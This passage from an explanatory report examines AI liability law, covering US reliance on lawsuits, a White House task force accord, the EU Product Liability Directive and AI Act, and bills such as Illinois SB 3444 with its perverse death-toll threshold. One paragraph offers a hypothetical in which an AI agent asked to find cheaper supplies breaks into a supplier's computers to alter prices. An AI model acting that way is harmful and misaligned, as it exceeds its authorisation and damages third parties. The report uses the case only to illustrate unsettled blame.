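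Insurers pricing a policy would want to know about such incidents, and so would courts if they adopted Weil's near-miss damages. Even the reports that developers must file are exempt from the states' public-records laws. Secrecy may encourage developers to be frank with officials, but it makes the reports less useful to insurers and victims.

### Washington's preference for lawsuits

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, wants product liability rather than an approval regime to discipline developers (Constantin 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame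 unclear*).

*If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Bessent said the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies. If developers believed this, they would have less reason to count on a bailout. But relying on liability for safety works best for accidents whose damages developers can afford to pay, and existing law does not require them to insure against larger ones.

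Lawyers also doubt that existing law covers harm done by AI agents. The main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. Weil warned that no one might be liable when an agent does something that would be a crime if a human did it. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that courts have set few precedents on how careful developers must be. Whether the developer or the user should pay is also unsettled, since both influence what a model does.

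Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to find cheaper supplies, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to change the prices. The shop did not ask for the break-in, and the agent's developer did not intend it. The supplier could sue both for negligence, but each could argue that the other was to blame.

This uncertainty weakens deterrence even for a company that could pay. If the firm with $100 billion in the running example thought courts had only a 50% chance of holding it liable, it would cut its spending on care from $2.2 billion to $1.2 billion, and the risk of an accident would rise from 3.2% to 4.5%. Clearer liability law would restore the original spending, but it would not reduce the risk below 3.2%.

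The White House has also sought voluntary commitments. Its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, launched in October 2026 and is carrying out an accord with six leading AI companies. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The government is due to set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. A company that broke its promise might lose the government's goodwill, but the accord gives officials no legal power to block its next model.

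The task force has taken a firmer tone on incidents. On 9 October it told companies to disclose them immediately and remedy any harm, but did not specify any consequences for refusing. According to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a page from the software company Emergent, the task force later urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. That could make developers less inclined to hide near misses, and would not necessarily restrict victims' claims.

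The task force may also let the industry regulate itself. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, could allow leading companies to set up a body to write safety and security standards. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective but needs government involvement to ensure safety and public trust. Such a body could require its members to insure one another or to pass a test before releasing a model, but a developer that disliked those terms could refuse to join unless Congress made membership compulsory.

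### Europe has stricter liability and a power to withdraw models

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes companies strictly liable for injuries and certain other losses caused by defective products, expressly including software and AI. The 1985 directive it replaces let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, as long as the cap was at least €70 million. The new directive removes that option, but the change matters only if the company can pay more than the old cap.

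The directive does not require developers to carry insurance. It lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims when the responsible companies are insolvent, but does not require them to. If a manufacturer is outside the EU, victims can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. This helps with Weil's concern about foreign developers, but the representative may be a small company with few assets.

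The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims obtain evidence and prove what had caused their injuries. In 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have required the Commission to consider compulsory insurance and strict liability in a later review, but it would not itself have required developers to insure.

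The European Parliament had gone further in 2020, when it asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Its plan would have capped compensation for deaths and injuries at €2 million for each harmful operation of a system. Insurance up to that limit would have been suitable for a factory worker's injury by a robot, but would have covered almost none of the losses from a catastrophe.

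The AI Act, a separate EU law, regulates developers before anything goes wrong. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

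The developer can release the model without prior approval. But if the Commission is concerned about a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, even before an accident. A recall would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

The EU's fines are much larger than those of the American states. If Anthropic earned revenue at its third-quarter rate for a full year, a fine of 3% of that revenue would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' worth.

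The Act also sets duties, not yet in force, for AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. Providers will have to show that these systems meet the Act's requirements before selling them, although many will be able to do the assessment themselves. Some will need an outside assessor, which must normally carry liability insurance, but the Act does not require the company that built the system to carry it.

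### Bills to extend liability, and a bill to remove it

Two proposals in Congress would make it easier to hold developers liable. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would apply to developers that fail to reasonably limit their models' hacking abilities. Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in October 2026 that would make developers pay for harm even if they took reasonable care. Bills that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, but their sponsors can reintroduce them.

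Weil has also worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on bills to increase developers' liability. All these proposals could help victims win in court, but a bankrupt developer still couldn't pay them in full.

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm involves at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have helped with certain weapons, or acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify for protection, the developer would generally have to publish a safety protocol, follow it before release and publish a report on the model. It could instead agree to let a federal agency test its models, or to be bound by the safety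 requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act.

OpenAI supported the bill's approach, saying it reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology (Fortune, 2026). Weil told Fortune that giving developers near-total protection in return for such weak requirements was "pretty indefensible".

The threshold would create a perverse incentive. Suppose a careless developer's model kills people in a way the bill covers, and a court values each death at $13.7 million. The developer would owe about $1.36 billion for 99 deaths but nothing for 100, so it would be financially worse off if a precaution reduced the death toll from 100 to 99.

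The bill would also remove liability in some cases where the developer could pay for the damage. The protection would begin at $1 billion of property damage, a sum Anthropic could pay many times over. SB 315, the law Illinois did enact, contains no such protection.

In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model and called for mandatory checks on AI, according to *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (Sellers, 2026). If developers had to pass those checks before releasing a model, officials could stop a dangerous release, a power American law does not currently give them. But a developer could pass every check without insurance, so a legislature that also wanted victims to be paid would have to require insurance separately.
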